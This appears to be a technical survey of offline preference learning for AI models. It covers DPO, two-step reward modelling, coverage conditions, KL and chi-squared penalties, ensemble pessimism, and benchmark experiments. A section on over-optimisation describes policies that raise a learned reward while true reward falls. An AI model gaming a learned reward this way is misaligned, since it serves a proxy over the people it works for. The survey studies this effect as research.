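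Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with the two-step method assuming unlimited data. If the reward class is too simple but the policy class contains π_β, DPO finds the best penalised policy and the two-step method may not. If the reward class is adequate but the policy class is too simple, the two-step method finds the best policy in the class. DPO may miss it, because it chooses the policy whose implied reward best fits the logged comparisons, and that policy need not be the best. When both classes are too simple and correspond to each other exactly, the two methods do equally well. This last case includes a nonlinear reward with the same features for reward and policy, so when the reward is nonlinear, DPO can have an advantage only if the policy has richer features. In practice the policy is often the larger model.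 Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT had a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion.

They also find a statistical advantage for the two-step method when only k of the d features affect the reward. DPO's estimation error in their construction is at least of order d/n, whereas a reward estimator restricted to k nonzero weights achieves k·log(d)/n, apart from smaller factors. With 1,000 features of which five affect the reward, the second bound is about 29 times smaller, ignoring constants. The gain depends on restricting the number of nonzero weights, which plain maximum likelihood doesn't do.

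### Does DPO need the log to cover everything?

The results so far assume adequate coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare how much coverage is needed by DPO and by methods that generate responses from the current policy during training and score them with the learned reward model. The latter methods are "online" only in a limited sense, because nobody labels the new responses and the log of comparisons stays fixed.

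Suppose the log comes from a reference policy that takes A and B half the time each and never takes C. If the trained policy can set each action's probability freely, its DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(A) to π(B). With that ratio fixed, a policy that takes C 1% of the time fits the log as well as one that takes it 90% of the time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same observation about responses the logging policy never produces. Since π_ref(C) is zero, both policies that take C have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

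Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the implied rewards are accurate for every logged response, including the constant that comparisons can't determine. If β is 0.1 and each implied reward is 0.01 too low, the logged responses lose 9.5% of their probability, all of which can go to C. They conclude that DPO requires global coverage, meaning that π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) stays below some constant for every policy π. However, the failure they prove is that J_β becomes infinitely negative, which is entirely due to the penalty. If C's true reward is 0.8, as in the original example, moving probability to it would reduce the expected reward little or not at all.

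The two-step method can't make this mistake if the estimated rewards are bounded, because it multiplies π_ref(C) = 0 by a finite number. When all estimated rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the learned policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance.

The separation depends on rewards being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that with an unbounded reward model, the two-step method could fail in the same way. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as the two-step method if the learner first discarded every policy with a divergence above 2R′/β. So DPO's weakness here is that it doesn't limit unlogged responses, and a learner could in principle add that limit without fitting a separate reward model.

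The weaker coverage condition can still be very demanding. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence is 20. A policy within this limit could always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 485 million samples.

To approximate the missing limit, Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed from the current policy's responses. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained to summarise posts, had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, as judged by GPT-4. Its KL divergence from the reference was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. HyPO still had a lower win rate than the full two-step method.

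Moving probability to unlogged responses can be correct. Song and colleagues consider three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), which the reference policy produces equally often. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the log compares only the second response with the third. The log still covers the first response, because the feature difference between the first and second is the same as that between the second and third. With β = 0.5 and enough comparisons, DPO raises the first response's probability from 33% to 67% and lowers the other two. If the policy didn't share features across responses, the comparisons would provide no basis for this extrapolation.

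A developer who can still collect labels may be able to avoid the coverage problem. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method for sampling DPO pairs that a developer can compute before training, and proves that it converges in two rounds regardless of the original coverage.

### A stronger penalty

Song and colleagues conjecture that the two-step method with a KL penalty can't achieve a guarantee that depends only on coverage of the best policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why the penalty is too weak and replace it with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Up to constants, that divergence is the average probability ratio

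C(π) = E_π[ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

In the three-action example, C(π) is 2.2 for always taking A and 20 for always taking C. This ninefold difference reflects how much less information the log contains about C, whereas the corresponding KL divergences differ by a factor of less than 4.

The advantage of this penalty comes from the way errors carry over from the log to a new policy. Suppose the estimated reward differences have a root-mean-square error of e on pairs that the reference policy generates. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error for actions from π, relative to the reference, is at most e√C(π). Subtracting a penalty of βC(π) leaves

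e√C(π) − βC(π) ≤ e²/(4β)

for every policy. The learner can therefore overestimate its chosen policy by only a limited amount after the penalty, even if the log covers that policy poorly. A KL penalty has no such property, because C(π) can grow exponentially with the KL divergence. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference does. Under the χ² penalty, the limit is of the order of 11.

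The resulting algorithm, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s). The logarithm is still needed because a χ² penalty alone can give some actions zero probability, and the formula that recovers the reward from the policy then fails. Huang and colleagues also clip the difference between the two implied rewards.

They bound the suboptimality in true reward relative to any policy π by a constant times √(C(π)/n), if β is chosen well. The best β depends on C(π), which the learner doesn't know. If β is instead proportional to 1/√n, the bound becomes a constant times C(π)/√n. In both cases, the constant grows exponentially with the reward range, as in the earlier bounds for confidence-set pessimism.

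A four-action example shows how the penalties differ. Under the reference policy, a safe action with reward 0.5 has probability 1/2. Two rare actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, have probability 1/(2n) each. The fourth action has reward 0 and the remaining probability. In about 14% of logs neither rare action appears, so maximum likelihood can't identify the good one. If it picks the wrong one, then with n = 1,000 and β = 0.07, DPO takes the bad rare action 56% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.28 lower than the safe action's.

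Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's loss in this example doesn't shrink with n for any β up to 1/(2 log n). A somewhat larger β avoids the problem. With β near 0.14, the loss is only 0.03, and in general β = 1/log n reduces it to about 1/√n. χPO still does better, with a loss of about 0.003 at its best β. Their appendix gives a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every β. A popular fix, which adds a term to DPO for imitating the reference policy, also fails there.

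With linear features, the guarantee for Zhu's pessimistic algorithm can cover actions that are missing from the log, but χPO's guarantee cannot, because C(π) depends on how often the log contains an action and not on the action's features. In Zhu's four-action log, the best action never appears, so C(π) is infinite for the policy that takes it and χPO has no useful guarantee. Zhu's coverage factor for that policy is close to 1. Huang and colleagues say that their proof technique does not appear to be able to give such feature-based guarantees.

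### Pessimism from an ensemble

χPO also requires the learner to know the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its responses. Developers often don't have them. The responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) for such cases.

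PEPO divides the log into L equal parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. For every response, it takes the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns, adjusts it as described below, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because each policy implies a reward, taking the lowest probability is close to taking the lowest of L reward estimates. The policies' probabilities differ most for responses with few comparisons, so those responses lose the most probability.

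Dividing the three-action log into five parts gives each part 180 comparisons of A with B and 20 of C with B. The lowest of the five estimates would typically be about 0.8 for A and 0.5 for C, compared with 1.00 and 1.10 from the full log, so the ensemble would usually favour A. This calculation leaves out the rescaling and the adjustment.

The adjustment deals with a problem that led Zhu and colleagues to introduce a reference vector. In the Bradley-Terry model, underestimating the chance that A beats C means overestimating the chance that C beats A, so a learner can't be pessimistic about both. Barla and colleagues train with a model that allows ties:

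P(a beats b) = exp(Δ/2) / ( exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) + λ )

where Δ is the implied reward difference and λ is larger for pairs about which the learner is less certain. With Δ = 0 and λ = 2, each action wins 25% of the time and the rest are ties. Both estimates are then below the true 50%. The final policy also reduces the probability of responses for which the model predicts many ties.

Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for PEPO that depends on coverage of only one policy and does not require knowing the logging distribution. The guarantee holds in the tabular setting, where actions share no features, so it does not cover learning one action's reward from comparisons of others. In their experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Zephyr, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and also performed well on Yi-34B. They train the policies in the ensemble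 as small add-ons to one model, but generating a response requires either rejection sampling, which discards some candidates, or an approximation that combines the policies token by token.

### Which policy an offline method can reach

The best policy may be the wrong standard for DPO and its variants. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) defines a benchmark as the policy that minimises the expected training loss for every possible pair of responses at once. For DPO with Bradley-Terry labels, this is the best penalised policy π_β. For variants that leave the reference policy out of the training loss, the benchmark is proportional to exp(r/β) alone. In the three-action example with β = 0.1 and the true rewards, DPO's benchmark takes action A 98.5% of the time, and the benchmark without a reference takes it 88%.

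Agarwal and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the benchmark to the learned policy. Their coverage condition concerns only the benchmark. With linear features, it compares the average outer product of the features under the benchmark with the same average under the log, so an action can be well covered without appearing in the log. Their result is compatible with Song's negative result because they assume that all log-probabilities are bounded, which rules out a reference policy that never takes some action.

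A large bound on the log-probabilities weakens the guarantee, however, because the guarantee gets worse as the curvature of the training loss falls, and the logistic loss is nearly flat at large reward differences. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. On a summarisation benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss did better than DPO's logistic loss, and that removing the reference policy made results slightly but consistently worse.

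The squared loss has a drawback when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. For a single pair, its minimiser is 2p − 1, where p is the first action's chance of winning. In the three-action example, these values are 0.462 for A against B, 0.380 for C against B, and 0.100 for A against C. A single policy could minimise the loss for all three pairs only if the third value equalled the first minus the second, which is 0.082. The benchmark therefore doesn't exactly exist, but Agarwal and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for approximate cases like this.

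### Faster rates under a penalty

If the learner's goal is the penalised objective itself, its loss can shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The reason is that J_β is curved around its maximum. By the identity above, a policy based on estimated rewards falls short by β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β). When the errors in the rewards are small compared with β, this is approximately

(variance of the reward error under π_β) / (2β)

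Halving the estimation errors divides the penalised loss by four. These errors shrink as 1/√n, so the loss shrinks as 1/(βn). An error that is the same for every action has no variance across actions, so the argument applies to comparisons as well as scores.

In the three-action example, the estimate for C is 0.30 too high. With β = 1, the policy based on this estimate has a penalised loss of 0.003. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.045. This is about seven times what the approximation gives, because the error is three times as large as β.

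Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out where the rate changes for logged scores. Their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each action's average score and inserts the result into the formula for π_β. For S states, A actions and a largest probability ratio C between π_β and the reference, the penalised loss is, apart from logarithmic factors,

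- SAC/(βn) if β is above about √(SAC/n)
- √(SAC/n) if β is below that level.

Lower bounds match both rates. If SAC = 100 and β = 0.1, the rate changes at about 10,000 scores. With a million scores, the two expressions equal 0.001 and 0.01, and the first applies.

The two lower bounds use different hard problems. In the strong-penalty problems, the learner has to estimate the rewards of many actions accurately, because each reward affects the probabilities in π_β. In the weak-penalty problems, a third of the actions tie for best. The best penalised policy spreads its probability over all the tied actions, so its probability ratio is 3 however many actions there are.

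The 1/n rate is consistent with the 1/√n lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, because that bound concerns true reward without a penalty. Their hard problems have reward gaps between actions of order 1/√n, and choosing the wrong action loses the whole gap. With a fixed β, a gap this small barely changes the best penalised policy, and ignoring it lowers the penalised objective by only about gap²/β, which is of order 1/(βn).

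When the goal is high true reward, the analysis must also include the reward lost to the penalty. Coming within a small amount x of the best policy requires β proportional to x. The bound 1/(βn) then falls to x only when n is of order 1/x², which is the slow rate again. Nika's choice of β proportional to √(d_P/n) balances the same two terms.

The evidence on constants is less favourable for comparisons. According to Ji and colleagues, Wu and colleagues' fast rate for the greedy policy includes a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Ji and colleagues' own bounds don't have this factor, but they cover only scores.

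Two other results extend the fast rate, again without using comparisons. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves the fast rate for the reversed penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's actions. As in the earlier result, the rate is slow again when the penalty is weak.

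*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies a method that updates its estimates of long-run value one observation at a time, in tasks with H steps. The number of samples the basic version needs to come within x of the best penalised policy is proportional to 1/x, but it includes a factor of exp(H(H+1)/β), which is about 10 trillion for five steps and β = 1. A second algorithm, KLPQ, keeps the 1/x rate and removes this exponential factor.

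## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Experiments with a true reward hidden from the learner can measure how many comparisons it needs in practice, which the proofs don't establish, and test whether the rates and coverage conditions matter for logs of ordinary size. They can't show how people label, because a program produces the labels. In small simulations, that program usually draws labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so all the assumptions of the theory hold. For simulated robots, experimenters more often use a "scripted teacher", which adds up the true rewards in each of two recorded segments and always labels the one with the higher total as preferred. This violates the Bradley-Terry model, because the teacher never makes a mistake.

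### Simulations of the linear model

Zhu and colleagues ran the greedy and pessimistic policies on their four-action log, in which only one comparison shows how bad two of the actions are. They varied the length of the log from 10 to 500 comparisons and repeated each simulation 100 times. As the log grew, the error in the weights shrank in the Σ norm and the pessimistic policy's loss fell, but the greedy policy still performed poorly.

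The single informative comparison misleads the greedy policy in about 27% of logs, and the policy then loses at least 1.0. In the other logs it loses at most 0.1. The construction therefore implies an expected loss of about 0.31 with 10 comparisons and 0.28 with 500. This difference is smaller than the standard error of an average over 100 repetitions, which is about 0.04, so the simulated curve should look flat.

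If 10% of the comparisons were informative however long the log was, the greedy policy's expected loss would fall from 0.31 with 10 comparisons to about 0.10 with 100 and 0.015 with 500. The flat curve, like the theorem, therefore depends on the log having only one informative comparison at every length.

With a₃ as the reference, the pessimistic policy chooses between a₃ and the best action, a₄, which is better by only 0.1. If the penalty came from the error bound with explicit constants, the policy would usually return a₃ until the log had roughly 40,000 comparisons, and its loss would stay at 0.1 throughout the simulated range. For the loss to fall as the log grows from 10 to 500 comparisons, the penalty must be much smaller than the bound gives. The simulation therefore supports pessimism with a modest penalty, a case the theorem does not cover.

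Zhu and colleagues also compared learning from the full likelihood of rankings with splitting the rankings into pairs, using 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine actions. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution. Both estimates converged. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was wider for nine actions than for four. This agrees with the large-sample variances but not with a literal reading of the bounds for finite logs. The simulation also covers unequal rewards, for which the earlier hand calculation of a 6% or 14% saving does not hold.

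The exponential rate that Chen and Tan proved is harder to observe this way. In the three-action example, the learner ranks C above A in about 0.3% of logs with 10,000 comparisons. An experimenter who simulated 100 such logs would have about a three in four chance of seeing no mistakes, and would need around 33,000 logs to estimate the probability of a mistake to within 10%. Typical simulations thus show only the beginning of the exponential decline, where it is easy to confuse with a slower rate.

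### A linear reward on learned features

Control tasks test the linear model on something closer to a real problem, because nobody supplies suitable features. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, learn the features from recordings that contain no rewards. Their method, FB-PbRL, has three basic steps:

1. Train a network on the recordings to give each state a vector of 50 or 100 features. Alongside it, train a family of policies, one for each possible "task vector".
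2. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Average the features over each labelled segment, and choose the weights that best explain the labels under a logistic loss.
3. Convert the weights into a task vector and use the policy that belongs to it.

These steps amount to fitting a linear reward by maximum likelihood and then using a greedy policy. However, the practical version compares only the directions of a segment's features and the weights, ignoring their lengths. An optional fourth step continues to train the features and policies while refitting the weights, so the features are no longer fixed.

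Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using four simulated bodies: a two-legged cheetah, a walker, a four-legged robot and a point that moves through a maze of four rooms. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the best possible score is 1,000. The learner had 5 million recorded steps for each body and 2,000 labelled pairs of 200-step segments for each task.

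To check the linear assumption, they regressed the true rewards on the frozen features. The mean squared error ranged from 0.0004 to 0.058 across the tasks, which they describe as extremely low. But an error of 0.058 means the predictions were typically off by 0.24 per step, which is large for a reward between 0 and 1. The errors were lowest in the maze, where the reward is zero almost everywhere. A model that always predicted zero could also have a very small error there, so the regression is weak evidence that the features capture the maze reward.

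### Comparisons against true rewards

FB-PbRL's design makes it possible to compare the two types of label on similar frozen features. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal scale, as the pre-training encourages, averaging each feature multiplied by the observed reward gives the linear regression estimate of the weights. Yang and colleagues used this estimate with 10,000 true rewards. The table gives average scores over the four tasks for each body:

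| | Comparisons, frozen features | True rewards, frozen features | Comparisons, features trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 424 | 386 | 622 |
| Walker | 533 | 720 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 663 | 562 | 847 |
| Point in a maze | 69 | 399 | 571 |
| Average | 422 | 516 | 701 |

(The first cheetah figure is the average of the four task scores. The printed average, 345, does not match them.)

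Comparisons did better than regression on numerical labels for two bodies and worse for the other two. The comparisons drew on up to 800,000 recorded steps and the regression on only 10,000, but the regression had a separate number for every step, whereas the comparisons gave one label per 400 steps.

Yang and colleagues also tested comparisons drawn from only 10,000 steps, cut into 400 segments of 25 steps. With further training of the features, FB-PbRL averaged 826 on the four-legged robot and 699 on the walker. With true rewards and frozen features, the scores were 562 and 720. They present this as evidence that preferences can match or beat true rewards, but they trained the features further only with preferences. A fair test would also train them further with the true rewards.

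Coverage had a much larger effect than the type of label in one of the maze tasks. The recordings came from a program that explored without a goal and spent most of its time near its starting point in the top left room. With further training, FB-PbRL scored 927 when the goal was in that room but only 6 when it was in the bottom right room. The frozen features with true rewards also scored poorly there, at 236. Labelling more pairs of the same recordings could not have added the missing states.

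The number of labels mattered less, as cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced the four-legged robot's score by only about 10%. Changing the segment length had little effect on the walker's average score, which ranged from 763 with 200-step segments to 809 with 100-step segments. When the experimenters corrupted some labels at random, performance declined gradually as the corruption rate rose to 20%, the highest rate in the main test.

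### Benchmarks that don't need a reward

A high score is evidence that an algorithm learned from the comparisons only if it could not have scored as well without them. Shin, Dragan and Brown found that some standard offline benchmarks can be solved with an uninformative reward, which later researchers call the "survival instinct" of offline reinforcement learning. Offline algorithms avoid actions that are rare in the recordings, so if the recorded behaviour is already good, staying close to it can produce a good score whatever the reward.

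Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL, a widely used set of offline benchmarks, for this reason. Their data came from a program that explored rather than from a competent policy, so imitating it should usually work badly. The task of standing still on four legs may be an exception, since several competing methods scored above 700 on it but did much worse at walking and running.

In *OPRIDE*, a different group, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), tested the problem directly on robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each dataset had 1,000 trajectories, 50 from a noisy version of a competent program and 950 from a policy that acted at random 80% of the time. The group trained on a reward of zero, on random numbers and on the negative of the true reward, and compared the results with OPRIDE, their method for learning a neural-network reward from ten comparisons.

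The next table shows average scores across the seven tasks in this test. It also includes results on the same tasks for three earlier methods that also had ten comparisons: OPRL (Shin, Dragan and Brown), Preference Transformer, and information directed reward learning (IDRL). Scores are normalised so that 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Reward used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Negative of the true reward | 18 |
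| Random | 36 |
| Zero | 37 |
| Learned by OPRL | 12 |
| Learned by Preference Transformer | 27 |
| Learned by IDRL | 46 |
| Learned by OPRIDE | 60 |

OPRIDE clearly did better than the uninformative rewards on average, but not on every task. On an object-pushing task, it scored 59.1, compared with 57.5 for a zero reward. OPRL and Preference Transformer each did worse than a zero reward on six of the seven tasks, so a bad reward model can be worse than none. Part of OPRIDE's lead over these methods may come from avoiding this problem.

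However, the zero-reward scores are hard to reconcile with another result in *OPRIDE*. With a reward of zero, the offline algorithm used there should just imitate the recordings, yet *OPRIDE* reports a score of only 1.2 for imitation on the pushing task. The zero-reward runs used separate code, which may explain the difference. Newer benchmarks can reduce the problem, but a zero-reward run on the same data with the same code is still the most direct check.

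### Choosing which pairs to label

OPRL and OPRIDE both choose which pairs are labelled, so they are offline only in the weaker sense that the recordings are fixed. Their results are still useful evidence about which comparisons a log should include.

For a linear reward, Zhu and colleagues suggest labelling the pair whose feature difference is covered worst, which is the one with the largest

‖φ(s,a) − φ(s,a′)‖_M⁻¹, where M = Σ + λI

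In the three-action example with λ = 0, the squares of these values are 1.1 for A against B, 10 for C against B and 11.1 for A against C. The rule therefore selects the direct comparison of A with C, which is the one the learner needs.

The rule doesn't always choose this well, because it doesn't account for whether an action could be best. If the example had a fourth action that was certainly terrible but had never been compared, the rule would select that action for comparison first.

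OPRIDE is designed to avoid this waste. It trains two reward models on the labels so far and uses each to estimate the long-run values of the recorded segments. It then selects the pair of segments for which the two models' estimates of the difference in long-run value are furthest apart. Yang and colleagues give an example in which two actions end the task and have very uncertain immediate rewards, while other actions lead to states with high returns. Comparing the first two actions would reduce uncertainty about the reward but wouldn't help find the best policy.

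OPRIDE tests the idea on seven Meta-World tasks, only some of which are in the table. With ten randomly chosen comparisons, the average score was 58. Choosing pairs on which the models disagreed about the immediate reward gave 57, and choosing by disagreement about long-run value gave 83. Choosing by uncertainty about the reward was thus no better than choosing at random. This does not directly refute the rule for linear rewards, because OPRIDE's reward models are neural networks and their disagreement is only a rough measure of uncertainty.

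Labels can also come from the learner's own reward model. In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model of the environment, use it to generate new pairs of trajectories, and label them with an ensemble of reward models. They keep a pair only if the ensemble's prediction is confident and its members agree. In experiments on D4RL, they report performance comparable to a baseline's while using fewer preference labels.

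In the linear model, generated pairs can't replace comparisons that are missing from the log. The learner in the three-action example would give C a 52.5% chance of beating A. A confidence filter would discard that pair, and without one, the learner would reinforce its own mistake. Generated pairs are more likely to help when a flexible reward model overfits the few available labels.

### Over-optimisation

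Zhu and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who found that as a policy is trained against a learned reward model, the true reward first rises and then falls, an effect called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people, so they could measure the "true" reward throughout.

The penalised policies in the three-action example follow the same pattern as β falls from 1 to 0.01. The learned reward rises throughout, but the true reward drops once the policy switches from A to C.

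In the FB-PbRL experiments, Yang and colleagues trained a separate neural network to predict rewards from the comparisons, then used its predictions to choose the task vector for two walker tasks. Scores were much lower than with the true rewards. The predicted rewards were bunched in the middle of the range, which the researchers describe as over-optimisation.

The lower scores are better evidence of a problem than the bunching. Comparisons from a teacher that never makes mistakes don't determine the scale of the reward, so the learned reward could order everything correctly and still have the wrong spread. The experiment shows that the learned reward was inaccurate, but it didn't vary how hard the policy was optimised, so it doesn't show the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

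A related test suggests that a simpler reward model helps. Fitting the task vector directly to the comparisons scored 622 on the cheetah and 847 on the four-legged robot, while using the separate reward network scored 537 and 714. The features were trained further in both cases. Fewer weights are easier to estimate from 2,000 labels, although the two training procedures also differ in other ways.

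### Penalties for uncertainty

Pessimism should reduce over-optimisation, but practical versions have had mixed results. *OPRIDE* tests two penalties on the seven tasks used for choosing pairs. One lowers the estimated reward where it is uncertain, which is closer to the penalty in the proofs. The other lowers the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps on which the value estimates disagree most.

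| Method, with ten random comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|
| No penalty (Preference Transformer) | 46 |
| Lower rewards where uncertain | 47 |
| Lower discount factor where uncertain | 58 |

Lowering rewards helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Reducing the discount factor worked better, perhaps because it stops errors in distant rewards from accumulating. This explanation applies only to tasks with many steps, and the result gives little information about pessimism in a single decision.

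In a separate comparison, the paper reports a much larger advantage for penalising the discount factor over penalising rewards, 83 to 47. But the scores for penalised rewards are identical to those with random comparisons, while the scores for the penalised discount factor are those of the full OPRIDE method, which chooses its comparisons. The 11-point difference in the table is a fairer estimate of the effect of the penalty.

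No ensemble is necessary when the reward is linear in frozen features. A developer could compute Zhu's penalty exactly for a language model by using the output of the second-last layer as φ and subtracting f · ‖φ − v‖_M⁻¹ from each response's estimated reward. This version penalises each response separately instead of a policy's average features.

The computation is cheap. With 4,096 features, a common size for a model with several billion parameters, M has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the model has weights. The difficulty is in choosing f. When λ is zero, the squared coverage factors of the logged pairs have a simple average:

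(1/n) Σᵢ δᵢᵀΣ⁻¹δᵢ = trace(Σ⁻¹Σ) = d

The coverage factor of a typical logged pair is therefore about √d, or 64 here. The error bound in Lemma 3.1 is at least about 4√(d/n), leaving out its unspecified constant. For 100,000 comparisons, the penalty on the difference between two logged responses would then be about

4√(d/n) × √d = 4d/√n ≈ 52

A reward difference of 3 means that the better response wins 95% of the time, so a penalty of 52 would outweigh the estimates. The standard error of the difference is about 2√(d/n), or 0.40, if the responses are evenly matched. The theoretical penalty is much larger because it accounts for errors in all 4,096 directions at once.

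A developer would have to choose a much smaller f by experiment and give up the guarantee. The theoretical penalty would be smaller if the features varied in far fewer directions than there are features. Zhu and colleagues expect this, because the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. With 50 effective directions, the penalty would be about 0.6 and the standard error 0.04.

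Freezing the features is also a strong restriction. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to build a valid confidence set when the features change slowly during training. In the FB-PbRL experiments, further training raised the average score with comparisons from 422 to 701, so freezing the features to keep the exact penalty might lower the score by more than the penalty could raise it.

### How the results fit the proofs

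The effect of adding labels in these experiments is consistent with the general form of the theory. Yang and colleagues bound OPRIDE's suboptimality by the sum of an error from the recordings and an error from the comparisons, and only the second shrinks as labels are added. On the pushing task, the score rose from 51 with 10 comparisons to 83 with 30, but only to 84 with 100. On a disassembly task, it levelled off at about 38. By then, something other than the number of labels was limiting the score.

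The constants are much less realistic. The total rewards of two 200-step segments can differ by 200 when each step's reward is between 0 and 1. If labelers followed the Bradley-Terry model for these totals, the factor 1/γ in the worst-case bound would be about e²⁰⁰, and no real dataset would be large enough for the guarantee to be useful. FB-PbRL nevertheless learned good policies from 2,000 comparisons of such segments.

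This does not contradict the bounds, because FB-PbRL's loss uses average features, which removes the growth with segment length, and its scripted teacher does not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for FB-PbRL by applying Zhu's bound for trajectory comparisons, but that bound assumes Bradley-Terry labels. The guarantee also requires the comparisons to cover every direction of the features, because the method uses no pessimism.

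When a teacher never makes mistakes, large differences in total reward are easy to learn from, but the labels contain less information about the size of those differences. Except in the maze, FB-PbRL's teacher provides a little of this information by declaring a tie when two segments' totals differ by less than 5% of the average segment total. Success with this teacher therefore doesn't show that the same number of labels would be enough if the labeler sometimes preferred the worse segment, especially if it did so systematically rather than at random.

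## Studies of people who rate and compare

Comparisons are better data than scores if people make smaller or less systematic errors when comparing than when scoring. The 2023 analysis of ratings and preferences by Ji and colleagues is the most useful guide to what a study of people would need to measure.

### Distorted scores and distorted comparisons

In their model, a rater who sees an action with true reward r reports h(r, ε), where ε is normally distributed noise. The average report, h̄(r), rises with r but can distort the scale. In the earlier example, h̄(r) = r² describes a harsh rater who gives mediocre actions less credit than they deserve. The learner doesn't know h and treats the reports as rewards.

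Squaring keeps the actions in the right order but nearly hides small rewards. An action with a true reward of 0.1 gets an average score of 0.01, and if the noise has standard deviation 1, it takes 10,000 scores to bring the standard error down to 0.01. The smallest reward that n scores can distinguish from zero is therefore about n^(−1/4). Ji and colleagues prove that the loss can fall this slowly even when the log covers every action, so halving it takes 16 times as many scores. With undistorted comparisons it takes four times as many, because Zhu's bound falls as n^(−1/2). (The slow rate needs noise that stays the same size as the reward falls. In the printed example the noise is proportional to r², and a direct calculation for two actions then gives n^(−1/2) for scores too.)

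When the log covers only the best action well, pessimism can fail. The proof uses a log in which half of the scores are for the best action and the other half are spread over about n² bad ones, few of which appear more than once. The noise has heavier tails than a normal distribution. As the log grows, the largest upward error in a single score grows faster than a penalty based only on the noise's variance, so the learner keeps picking bad actions. A larger penalty that accounts for the tails restores convergence. The theorem doesn't describe a fixed problem, because the number of actions grows with the log. It also relies on noise with no upper limit. On a scale from 0 to 100, no error can exceed 100 points, so the growing penalty would eventually cover it.

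If the rater distorts comparisons in the same way, the Bradley-Terry formula applies to h̄(r) instead of r. The table shows how many labels are needed to rank two actions correctly 95% of the time, using a normal approximation and scores with noise of standard deviation 1.

| True rewards | Scores, squared | Comparisons, undistorted | Comparisons, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 84 | 270 | 83 |
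| 0.2 and 0 | 6,800 | 270 | 6,800 |

The first row has the rewards of A and C from the three-action example. Squaring widens the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.36, so the distortion helps here. It hurts only when the rewards of the actions that matter are near the low end of the scale, where the squared curve is flat.

For two actions, with scores and comparisons equally distorted, Ji and colleagues state that the number of scores needed is always less than 0.25σ² times the number of comparisons, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. The ratio is about 1 at σ = 1 in the table, and roughly σ² in general by direct calculation. Their proof counts the scores for only one of the two actions and misplaces a factor of four in a tail bound. With these errors corrected, scoring takes fewer labels than comparing when σ is below 1, rather than below 2. Their main conclusion,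 that only the noise levels matter if people distort both kinds of label equally, still holds.

### Agreement between raters

Experiments in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* found that people make different errors when they score items than when they compare them. Scores may therefore be worse than comparisons, even though anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) provides a formal test of whether direct comparisons and comparisons derived from scores follow the same distribution. A developer who has both kinds of label could run the test before pooling them.

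In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the same machine translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree.

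| | Errors, one at a time | Choice only, side by side | Errors, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 19% | 17% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 16% | 12% |

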